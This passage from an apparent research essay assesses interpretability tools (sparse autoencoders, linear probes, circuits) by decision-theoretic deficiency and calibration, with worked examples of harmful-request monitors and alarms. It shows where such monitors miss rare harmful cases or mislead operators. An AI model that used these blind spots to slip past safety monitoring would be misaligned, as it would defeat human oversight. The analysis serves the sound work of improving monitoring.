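Output divergence does lead to a guarantee, though for the model's outputs rather than its activations. Pinsker's inequality, with the divergence in nats, is

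TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2)

If the divergence is at most 0.02 nats on every prompt, the total variation distance between the original and altered next-token distributions is at most √0.01 = 0.1 on every prompt.

This is a statement about deficiency if we treat the prompt as the state and the model's next token as the observation. Someone who has the latents for every token of the prompt can run the decoder and the remaining layers, and so produce an imitation of the model's next token with an error of at most 0.1. Therefore,

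δ(latents, next token) ≤ 0.1

and anyone who decides from the model's next token could decide from the latents instead with a rise in risk of at most 0.1. The bound does not extend to people who decide from the activations, which may reveal much more than one token does. A refusal and a helpful answer can both begin with "I", for example, while the activations already differ.

Papers normally report the average divergence, which is a much weaker guarantee. An average of 0.02 nats can mean no change on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and a divergence of 20 nats on the last. A divergence that large can occur when a token the model was almost certain to choose now has a probability of about two in a billion.

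We can work out what the average does guarantee. The square root in Pinsker's inequality is concave, so the average total variation distance over the whole text is still at most 0.1. Now consider one kind of prompt that makes up a proportion p of the text. Its average divergence can be as high as 0.02/p, if all the divergence falls on prompts of this kind, so its average total variation distance is at most 0.1/√p:

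| Share of the text | Bound on the average distance for that kind of prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1.00 |

For a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the text, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. An operator looking for rare harmful requests would have to measure the divergence on those requests separately.

The guarantee also weakens for longer answers, because the divergences at successive tokens add up when the original model generates the whole answer. At 0.02 nats per token, a 25-token answer can have a total divergence of 0.5 nats, which gives a bound of 0.5. At 100 tokens, the bound reaches 1.

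### When variance and replacement loss disagree

The two kinds of measure can rank real autoencoders in opposite orders. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied replacing the activations at several layers at once. Much of what a later layer contains is carried forward from earlier layers, and separate autoencoders use latents to represent it again. Poduval and colleagues therefore fit a linear map with a constant term to predict each selected layer's activations from those of the previous selected layer, and train the later layer's autoencoder only on what the map fails to predict. They then add the prediction to the autoencoder's output to reconstruct the activations. They call the result a residualized sparse autoencoder, or ReSAE.

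They tested both kinds of autoencoder on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with between 40 and 320 active latents per layer. The ordinary autoencoders explained more variance at every setting (0.823 to 0.902, compared with 0.780 to 0.864 for the ReSAEs). But when each autoencoder received activations from an unmodified run, the ReSAEs gave lower cross-entropy at every setting. With 320 active latents, the ReSAEs' cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model, a replacement loss of 0.138.

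The ranking was less consistent when each autoencoder received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. Ordinary autoencoders then did better with very few active latents, while ReSAEs did better with 160 or more. On the larger model Gemma-2-9B, ReSAEs did better in this mode too, with replacement losses between 0.743 and 1.093, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary autoencoders. Even the better figures are poor, since a loss increase of 0.743 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half.

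Poduval and colleagues conclude that explained variance measures recovery in coordinates that have no special importance for the model, while cross-entropy measures what the model does. This is plausible, but the number of active latents may be another cause. A ReSAE reconstructs the fourth selected layer using latents from all four layers, so it can use about 1,280 active latents where the ordinary autoencoder has 320.

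For the same reason, a deficiency score for a ReSAE would depend heavily on which latents the reader sees. The latents for one later layer describe only what is new at that layer. If an earlier layer already represented that a request was harmful, the later layer's latents might not encode this. Their deficiency could then be large even though the latents from all the layers together lose very little.

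### SAEBench and its reliability

Disagreements like this are one reason researchers now use several measures. SAEBench has eight, including loss recovered, how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it will be active, how well a few latents identify a known concept, and how precisely changing some latents alters one fact in the model's answers without altering others. Karvonen and colleagues applied these measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

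Loss recovered at a given level of sparsity was a poor predictor of the other results. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested groups of latents to represent both broad and narrow concepts, was middling on loss recovered but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the measures into one score because users care about different things and any weighting would be arbitrary. The deficiency needs no such weighting because it takes the worst decision problem, but the problems must share a list of states. Several SAEBench tests change the latents and observe the effect, and a deficiency whose states are facts about the input doesn't cover those tests.

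*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later audited six of the tests used to judge overall quality, including one added after the original publication. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any difference in scores was noise. The most stable tests varied by about 0.2% of the score. *Targeted probe perturbation*, which removes the latents for one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work, varied by 23% when it removed 50 latents. Its average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

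The second check followed autoencoders through training, on the assumption that their scores should improve. With 500 latents removed, scores for targeted probe perturbation and *spurious correlation removal* both fell during training, so choosing an autoencoder by these scores would favour an untrained one. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on, for example, gender when it should identify a profession.

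For the third check, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and measured the quality of 35 autoencoders directly, as the alignment between their latents and the true features. Scores for identifying concepts from a few latents tracked this alignment fairly well, with rank correlations up to 0.87. Scores for targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with alignment at the standard setting. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

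Chanin recommends dropping both of these tests. The remaining tests are poor at detecting the small differences that designers usually care about. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of the seven were measures of reconstruction, and none of the tests separated autoencoders as clearly as squared error did. This may help explain why researchers keep relying on reconstruction error, which is precise and repeatable even though the two-entry example shows that it can measure the wrong thing.

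A deficiency estimate would also be noisy, because the sampling error with 1,000 examples per state, calculated earlier as about 0.10, is larger than many of the differences between autoencoders on these tests.

### Readable latents and useful ones

People who want to steer a model with latents might choose the autoencoder whose latents are most interpretable. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, the study of 90 autoencoders mentioned earlier, tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. It covered five designs at six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, the experimenters had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they amplified a latent while the model followed an instruction, and a language model judged whether the answer expressed the latent's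 concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active latents, and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

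The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer associated with steering performance, so a clear description does not help identify which of them steer best.

Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to interventions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and examined how well researchers could predict the effect of changing several latents together. Across three tasks, the share of variance that an autoencoder left unexplained had rank correlations between 0.005 and 0.028 with selection regret, the loss from choosing a worse set of latents than the best available. A measure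 of how far combined effects depart from the sum of the separate effects correlated more strongly with regret, at about 0.20 to 0.24. These correlations are also weak, but this measure at least concerns the researcher's decision about which latents to change together.

The latents' deficiency for facts about the input cannot predict any of these results, because two sets of latents can contain the same information about a request while their decoders push the model in different directions.

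### Failures that a deficiency score would catch or miss

Whether a deficiency score would catch a particular failure depends on what the reader sees. The table gives our own assessment for a score whose states are facts about the input:

| Failure | Caught if the reader sees all latents | Caught if the reader sees one labelled latent |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder drops a small entry that reveals the state | Yes | Yes |
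| A rare kind of harmful request looks like a harmless one | Only reliably if it has its own state | Only reliably if it has its own state |
| Several latents share one concept | No | Yes |
| Latents do not match the network's own features | No | Only if the latent predicts the state badly |
| Amplifying a latent does not have the expected effect | No | No |

*Feature absorption* is a common way for several latents to share a concept. In an illustration from Karvonen and colleagues, a latent seems to stand for "starts with S" but is active on only 95% of the words that start with S, because more specific latents activate on the other 5% instead. Someone who sees only this latent will miss those words. If it is never active on words that don't start with S, its deficiency with respect to a perfect indicator is about 0.05. Someone who sees all the latents can combine them and may lose nothing,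 so the deficiency of the full set can be zero.

A rotation can have a larger effect without changing the reconstruction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating a linear autoencoder's latents, and its decoder to match, leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged. For example, suppose z₁ is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and z₂ is an unrelated fair coin with the same two values. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the first latent into (z₁ + z₂)/√2. This is zero half the time, whether or not the request is harmful, so a reader who sees only this latent has to guess on half the requests. The deficiency of the first latent rises from 0 to 0.25, while the explained variance, the replacement loss and the deficiency of the two latents together stay the same.

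Many researchers want an autoencoder's latents to be the features that the network itself uses, not just to carry useful information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction is evidence of this. They made artificial activations with 100 entries, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, with some features much more common than others. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

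With real activations, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random. In one, the decoder's vectors were random and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's vectors were random. In a third, the decoder could learn but each of its vectors had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The results for one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, were:

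| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy with one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy is for identifying a known concept, and the editing score measures how precisely changes to latents alter single facts. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the random versions as matching the trained one. The best random version differs from column to column, and none matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across designs, layers and models, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing. The limit of 0.8 also leaves room for learning, because a vector with that similarity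 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. But a test on which a random decoder scores 0.692 and a trained one 0.721 is weak evidence that training has found the network's features.

The deficiency would not be better evidence of whether an autoencoder has found the true features. A large set of random latents can preserve a lot of information about the input, and an unlimited reader can use that information however it is encoded. On Chanin's artificial activations, a simple classifier with 16 latents could tell whether a given feature was active with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder. By the classifier bound derived earlier, 99% accuracy on balanced data implies a deficiency of at most 0.02 for that question, apart from sampling error. Yet the average alignment between the latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1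 would be perfect. A deficiency near zero for all these autoencoders would correctly measure how little they lose for the decision, but it would be almost no help in identifying which of them had found the features.

Retraining the autoencoder checks its features more directly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was close to its final value with 5 million. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched features learned from 500 million. Two autoencoders can therefore preserve the model's predictions about equally well but give an auditor largely different lists of features. If both lists support equally good decisions about the input, their deficiencies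 will be the same, even if neither list describes how the network computes its answer.

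## Probes under accuracy, calibration and deficiency

A monitoring system usually goes a step beyond a linear probe's score, w·h + b, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score is a garbling of the activations, and the alarm is a garbling of the score, so by the triangle inequality

δ(alarm, activations) ≤ δ(alarm, score) + δ(score, activations)

The score can be as good as the activations. Suppose harmful and harmless requests both produce Gaussian activations with the same covariance matrix. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio (the density of h for harmful requests divided by its density for harmless ones) is then a linear function of h. The best linear probe computes this function, and nothing else in h helps identify the state, so δ(score, activations) is 0.

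A linear score can also lose a lot. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between concepts that activations represent linearly and concepts that a linear probe can read. Its example is a network that represents a million concepts as directions in its activations, with 100 concepts active at once. Ignoring constant factors, nonlinear methods need an activation vector with about 920 entries to recover the active concepts, while linear methods need about 20,000. A typical activation vector has 4,096 entries, which is enough for nonlinear methods but far too few for linear ones.

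### What an alarm discards

Reducing a probe's score to an alarm can leave one decision unaffected and make another much worse. In our own example, the score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The alarm goes off whenever the score is positive.

If both kinds of request are equally common and both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, the best use of the score is to flag every request with a positive score. The alarm reports whether the score is positive, so someone with only the alarm loses nothing. The error rate is 15.9% either way, so accuracy on a balanced test set would be 84.1% in both cases and would not reveal any loss.

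Suppose the operator can also send a request to a human reviewer, which adds a loss of 0.159 in either state. With the full score, the best policy is to send requests with scores between −0.83 and 0.83 to the reviewer and to flag or pass the rest. The operator then makes a mistake on 3.3% of requests and sends 40.1% to the reviewer, for an average loss of 0.033 + 0.401 × 0.159 = 0.097. With only the alarm, the operator can't tell borderline cases from clear ones. Following the alarm and sending everything to the reviewer both give an average loss of 0.159, which is 0.062 more than with the full score.

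This is also the deficiency δ(alarm, score), so no decision problem with losses from 0 to 1 has a larger gap. We can check it with the formula of Kaissis and colleagues, which takes the largest gap in lowest error probability over all priors. That gap occurs when 15.9% of requests are harmful (or 84.1%, by symmetry), where the lowest error probability is 0.097 with the score and 0.159 with the alarm.

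Average loss also rises without a reviewer when one kind of error causes more loss than the other. If the two kinds of request are equally common and the operator can only flag or pass, the largest rise is 0.037, which occurs when one error causes about 5.3 times as much loss as the other. An operator who particularly fears missing harmful requests would like to flag some with slightly negative scores, but the alarm doesn't show which ones have them.

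The ROC curves show the same loss. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, using the score can catch 56.6% of harmful requests. Someone with only the alarm would catch 17.7%, because they would have to ignore about four-fifths of the alarms at random to get the rate that low.

### A small deficiency with four times as many misses

A low deficiency can look reassuring when it shouldn't. Consider another example of our own, in which the best ROC curves for the activations and for an approximation consist of straight lines between these points:

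| Source | Points on the curve (false-alarm rate, detection rate) |
|---|---|
| Activations | (0, 0), (0.01, 0.95), (1, 1) |
| Approximation | (0, 0), (0.01, 0.80), (0.10, 0.92), (1, 1) |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator misses 5% of harmful requests with the activations and 20% with the approximation. Yet the deficiency is only about 0.064. To calculate it, we shift the approximation's curve left and up by ε until it reaches the corner of the activations' curve at (0.01, 0.95). Between false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%, the approximation's curve has a slope of 0.12/0.09 = 4/3, so ε must satisfy

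0.80 + (4/3)ε + ε = 0.95

which gives ε = 0.064.

The deficiency is lower than the rise in misses because it allows both error rates to increase. With the approximation, the operator could accept a false-alarm rate of 7.4% and miss 11.4% of harmful requests. Each error rate is 6.4 percentage points higher than with the activations. But there are more than seven times as many false alarms, which may be too many for a fixed number of reviewers to handle.

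The deficiency is an especially coarse measure when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm. With either source, the best policy has a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms. Using the activations leads to 50 misses and a total loss of about 150, while using the approximation leads to 200 misses and a total loss of about 300. The deficiency only bounds the increase at 0.064 per request, or about 64,000 in total. This bound is useless because an operator who ignored both sources and passed every request would lose only 1,000.

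One can argue that the deficiency was never meant to describe a single operating point, and that anyone who cares about rare but serious events should report more than one number. With two states, the simplest way to do this is to publish both ROC curves. The largest vertical gap between them, 0.15 in this example, is the most the detection rate falls at any fixed false-alarm rate.

The other remedy is to rescale the loss, for instance so that passing every request has a loss of 1. The operator's loss then rises from 0.15 to 0.30. However, we have to calculate this rise for the operator's own losses and rate of harmful requests. Rescaling the deficiency's guarantee by the same factor gives 64, which is as useless as before.

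The AUC (area under the ROC curve), a common score for probes, has a similar weakness. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example, it falls only from 0.970 to 0.945. Sources with the same AUC can also differ in usefulness. The two monitors described earlier, one with no misses and the other with no false alarms, both have an AUC of 0.95, but each has a deficiency of about 0.08 with respect to the other.

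Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report the detection rate at 1% false alarms alongside the AUC. They trained probes to recognise spam from 1 to 10 spam examples and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. Among the five best kinds of probe, the larger set of ordinary emails raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and the detection rate by 0.093. The two measures favoured different training sets when the probes were tested on text messages instead, where the larger set raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 0.031.

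### Trusting a score as stated

The deficiency assumes that the reader knows what each score means, or can find out from labelled examples. But many people who see a score of 0.8 will simply assume that the request has an 80% chance of being harmful. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much this trust can cost. Let p be the stated probability and p̂ the actual proportion of harmful requests among those with score p. Let a(q) be the best action if the probability of harm is q. In terms of losses from 0 to 1, the *calibration decision loss* is

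CDL = sup over decision problems of { E[loss of a(p)] − E[loss of a(p̂)] }

This is the most that a reader who trusts the scores could gain from having them corrected. It is zero exactly when the scores are perfectly calibrated (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the scores are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the true proportions are 0.2 and 0.8. A reader who acts when the probability exceeds 0.5 loses nothing by trusting the scores, because the errors never move a score across 0.5. But suppose a reader can also send requests to review, and the penalty is just under 0.4 for a review and 1 for a wrong decision. A reader who trusts the scores sends every request to review, although deciding without review would bring an average penalty of only 0.2. Trusting the scores therefore loses just under 0.2 per request. By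 our calculation, the loss cannot exceed 0.2 in any decision problem, so the calibration decision loss is 0.2.

The deficiency of these scores with respect to the corrected ones is zero, because anyone can replace 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.8. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a more extreme case. A forecaster predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, when it never rains, and a 49.99% chance on the other half, when it always rains. Someone who knows this pattern can predict the weather perfectly, so the deficiency is zero even with respect to a perfect forecast. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day, so the calibration decision loss is 1.

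The opposite also happens, for instance with a score that gives every request the average rate of harm. The two measures thus describe different faults, and for a reader who trusts the score we can add them:

rise in average risk ≤ δ_π(score, activations) + CDL

The weighted deficiency δ_π is an upper bound on what even a well-informed reader loses by having the score instead of the activations. The calibration decision loss is an upper bound on the additional loss for a reader who takes the score at face value.

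The most popular measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average distance between p and p̂. Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The gap between these bounds matters in practice. Gopalan and Hu describe scores that spread evenly between ε and 1 and are always too high by ε. With ε = 0.05, the ECE is 0.05, but the calibration decision loss is only about 0.003, because few scores are close enough to a reader's threshold for the error to change the decision. At the other extreme, if every score is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.55, the calibration decision loss is 0.1, twice the ECE. (Hartline and colleagues state the upper bound without the factor of 2, but their own umbrella example has an ECE of 0.5001 and a loss of 1.)

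Estimating the calibration decision loss is difficult too. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, show that no finite number of examples is enough in general. If every request has a different score, each score comes with only one outcome, and one can't tell from the sample whether that outcome was random or depended on the score's last digits. Estimation becomes manageable if one considers only corrections that keep the scores in the same order, but this restriction can understate the loss. In the umbrella example, the best such correction is to give the same forecast every day, which would reduce the umbrella carrier's loss only from 1 to 0.5. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces the first measure that bounds the harm to every decision maker and that researchers can estimate from samples at close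 to the best possible rate.

Real probes can be badly calibrated even when they rank cases well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether medical statements are correct. Their mean ECE was 0.341 across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced it to 0.234. Platt scaling leaves the deficiency unchanged if the curve rises, because the original scores can be recovered from the scaled ones. Isotonic regression can increase the deficiency, because it gives the same value to all scores on the same step.

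### Latents in place of activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the study mentioned earlier, trained probes on latents for 113 datasets. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers took the activations at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two answers, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five methods that used the activations directly, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

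If the researchers had simply picked the winner on the test data, the side with more candidates would have had an advantage. They instead chose the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data, and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with the latent probes among the candidates and once without them. With plenty of balanced training data, a latent probe was the chosen method for 14 of the 113 questions, but including the latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

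| Difficulty | Range tested | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong training labels | Up to 50% flipped | No average improvement |
| Test prompts unlike the training prompts | 8 datasets | Often worse |

The validation data would have been misleading for the last two difficulties, so they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression on the activations.

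A latent can be useful for a narrower set of inputs than its label suggests. For example, a latent that seemed to stand for living rooms identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. Estimating the deficiency only on English text would not have revealed this failure.

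The choice of baseline also had a large effect. When both sides used only the last token, latent probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use all tokens, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each one, latent probes won on 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that positive and negative results for latents need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their baselines, classifiers and selection of latents.

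These results don't measure the deficiency of latents, because the probes used at most 128 of at least 16,000 latents, and a better classifier might have got more out of them. The deficiency is guaranteed to be at least half of any fall in AUC only if both AUCs come from the best possible rules. The results do support the conclusion that someone who has the activations and labelled examples, and only wants an accurate classifier, has little reason to switch to latents.

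Results from 2026 have done little to change this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces autoencoders that outperformed earlier ones on SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features. Linear probes on these activations identified the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the detection rate with the proportion of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Because the features are known, errors in the labels cannot explain this gap.

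Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the trouble lies in the encoder, which has to compute the latents in a single step. Their alternative, sparse coding, learns a list of directions and then searches afresh, for each input, for a few directions that add up to the activations. They trained probes on eight text-classification datasets and found these average accuracies:

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
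|---|---|---|
| Activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Autoencoder latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding's advantage over the activations is tiny here, but these tests don't include new combinations of familiar concepts, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect linear probes to fail. In artificial data with such combinations and up to 500 concepts, sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, sparse coding fell behind the linear probe. Repeating the search with the autoencoder's own directions barely helped, so the main problem was that the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions, not that its encoder was poor.

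The accuracies also limit how much the latents can lose on these eight datasets. A probe that reads the latents errs on 5.37% of examples, so by the classifier argument used earlier, the weighted deficiency is at most 0.054, averaged over the datasets and ignoring sampling error. If an unlimited reader switched from Gemma-2-2B's activations to these latents, their average risk would therefore rise by at most 0.054 for any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on these labels. The bound assumes that the labels are as common as in the test data, so it is of little use to an operator whose harmful cases are rare.

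## Circuits and causal abstractions under intervention

A circuit is a claim about how a network computes, whereas latents and probe scores describe what its activations contain. Researchers test claims about circuits by changing something inside the network and observing the output.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

In an *ablation*, a researcher overwrites the signal that a component sends. The replacement can be zero, the component's average signal over many prompts, or its signal on another prompt (resampling). To test a circuit, the researcher overwrites the signal of every component outside it and checks how much the model's output changes.

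An *interchange intervention* also copies a signal from another input, but it tests a hypothesis about what the signal means. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from addition. Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds 17 and 25 by the school method, and that two features of its activations hold the carried 1. If we copy those two features from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into a run on 17 + 25, the network should output 32 instead of 42. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such interventions in which the network outputs what the hypothesis predicts.

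*Causal abstraction* turns this kind of test into a definition. The hypothesis becomes a small causal model H, with variables such as the carry. A map τ translates the network's internal state into values of H's variables, and a map ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on H. H is an exact abstraction of the network N if, for every input b and every intervention i under consideration,

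τ(N_i(b)) = H_ω(i)(b)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running H.

Few hypotheses pass this test exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes an approximate version that requires choosing a measure of similarity between the two sides, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. For interchange intervention accuracy, the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

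### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A network can add the first two numbers first or the last two first, and the final sum is the same either way. Only an intervention on the intermediate result can distinguish the two methods. Suppose we copy this result from a run on 5 + 1 + 6 into a run on 2 + 3 + 4. The output should be 6 + 4 = 10 if the network adds the first two numbers first, and 2 + 7 = 9 if it adds the last two first.

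The fine-tuned network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had finished adding them by layer 11. Between those layers, each hypothesis about a partial sum was right for only some of the swaps. Only the hypothesis that the network computes the whole sum in a single step had perfect accuracy at every layer, and it doesn't explain how the network computes the sum.

Many tasks can be solved by more than one algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 had an accuracy above 96%. Comparing the networks' internal representations could show which algorithm a network used, even though accuracy could not.

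In Olah's toy model of the absolute-value function, described earlier, the recurring data point was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a feature of the form p × ReLU(λ p·x − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With λ = 1 and b = 2 (our own values), the feature's output at x = p is exactly p, which is correct, so a test at p alone would find no error. If the first entry of x is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the first three outputs of the true function become 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorising feature instead gives 0.9 for all three, because each of these outputs depends on all three inputs.

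Olah detects it with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the true one removed the memorising feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't present this as a complete solution. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. In real networks, where one neuron can serve several features, an exact match might not even be desirable.

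### A circuit that agrees 99% of the time

As described earlier, we can compare a circuit with the full network by treating each pair of an input and an intervention as a state, and the output as the observation. In an example of our own, there are 100 such pairs, and every output is "yes" or "no". The circuit and the network agree on 99 pairs, including several where both output "no". On the remaining pair, the network outputs "yes" and the circuit outputs "no".

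The average fidelity is 0.99. If the only permitted simulator returns the circuit's output unchanged, the score is the largest disagreement on any test, which is 1.

A freer simulator can recode the circuit's output. It should keep "yes" unchanged, because the network always outputs "yes" when the circuit does. Let b be the probability that the simulator changes "no" to "yes". Its error is b on the tests where the circuit and the network both output "no", and 1 − b on the exceptional test. The larger error is smallest at b = 0.5, so the deficiency is 0.5.

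This is the worst possible deficiency for yes-or-no outputs, since someone who ignored the circuit and tossed a coin would also have an error of 0.5 on every test. A circuit that is right 99% of the time therefore scores no better than a coin. The score comes from a decision problem in which someone must name the network's output, and the test is equally likely to be the exceptional one or one where the network and the circuit both output "no". Someone who sees only the circuit's output always sees "no" and is wrong half the time. Such a prior is strange for everyday use, but it is reasonable for an auditor if the exceptional intervention is, say, the one that disables a model's refusals.

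With equal weight on all 100 tests, the weighted deficiency is only 0.01, because the best simulator then leaves every "no" unchanged. If outputs are not random, the weighted deficiency is at most 1 minus the average fidelity. An interchange intervention accuracy of 99% therefore guarantees that deciding from the abstraction's output instead of the network's raises the average risk by at most 0.01, provided that inputs and interventions are distributed as in the tests. For a kind of intervention that makes up 1% of the tests, this accuracy guarantees nothing.

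Random testing can easily miss the exception. If each test has a 1% chance of including it, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time.

### Free simulators and free alignment maps

A free simulator can undo a circuit's consistent reversal of the network's answers, as described earlier. Causal abstraction also allows freedom in the choice of alignment map, a reversible function φ applied to the activations. Researchers usually intervene by applying φ, swapping some entries of the result, and applying the inverse of φ. They rarely swap the values of single neurons directly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations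 at every layer, and that for every output, each layer has some activation vector that leads to it.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a swap mixes entries from two inputs and usually creates a combination that no single input produces. The inverse of φ can map each new combination to any unused activation vector, including one that leads to the output the algorithm prescribes.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the Mary-and-John task. With a complex alignment map, an algorithm for the task still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples, so unrestricted maps can find a mechanism that isn't there. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only in the fully trained network. But they assume that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are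 encoded in other ways, so linear maps may miss a real mechanism. The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs, so limits on data and on the map's complexity offer some protection against finding false mechanisms.

The simulator has much less power than the alignment map. It receives only the circuit's output and cannot restore information that the output lacks, so the deficiency in the 99% example stays at 0.5. The alignment map determines which change to the network corresponds to each change to the algorithm, so changing the map changes the experiment itself. With the best unrestricted map, the deficiency is zero for every algorithm the theorem covers. Anyone who uses the deficiency to judge a causal abstraction therefore has to restrict the alignment map first.

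### MIB's circuit scores

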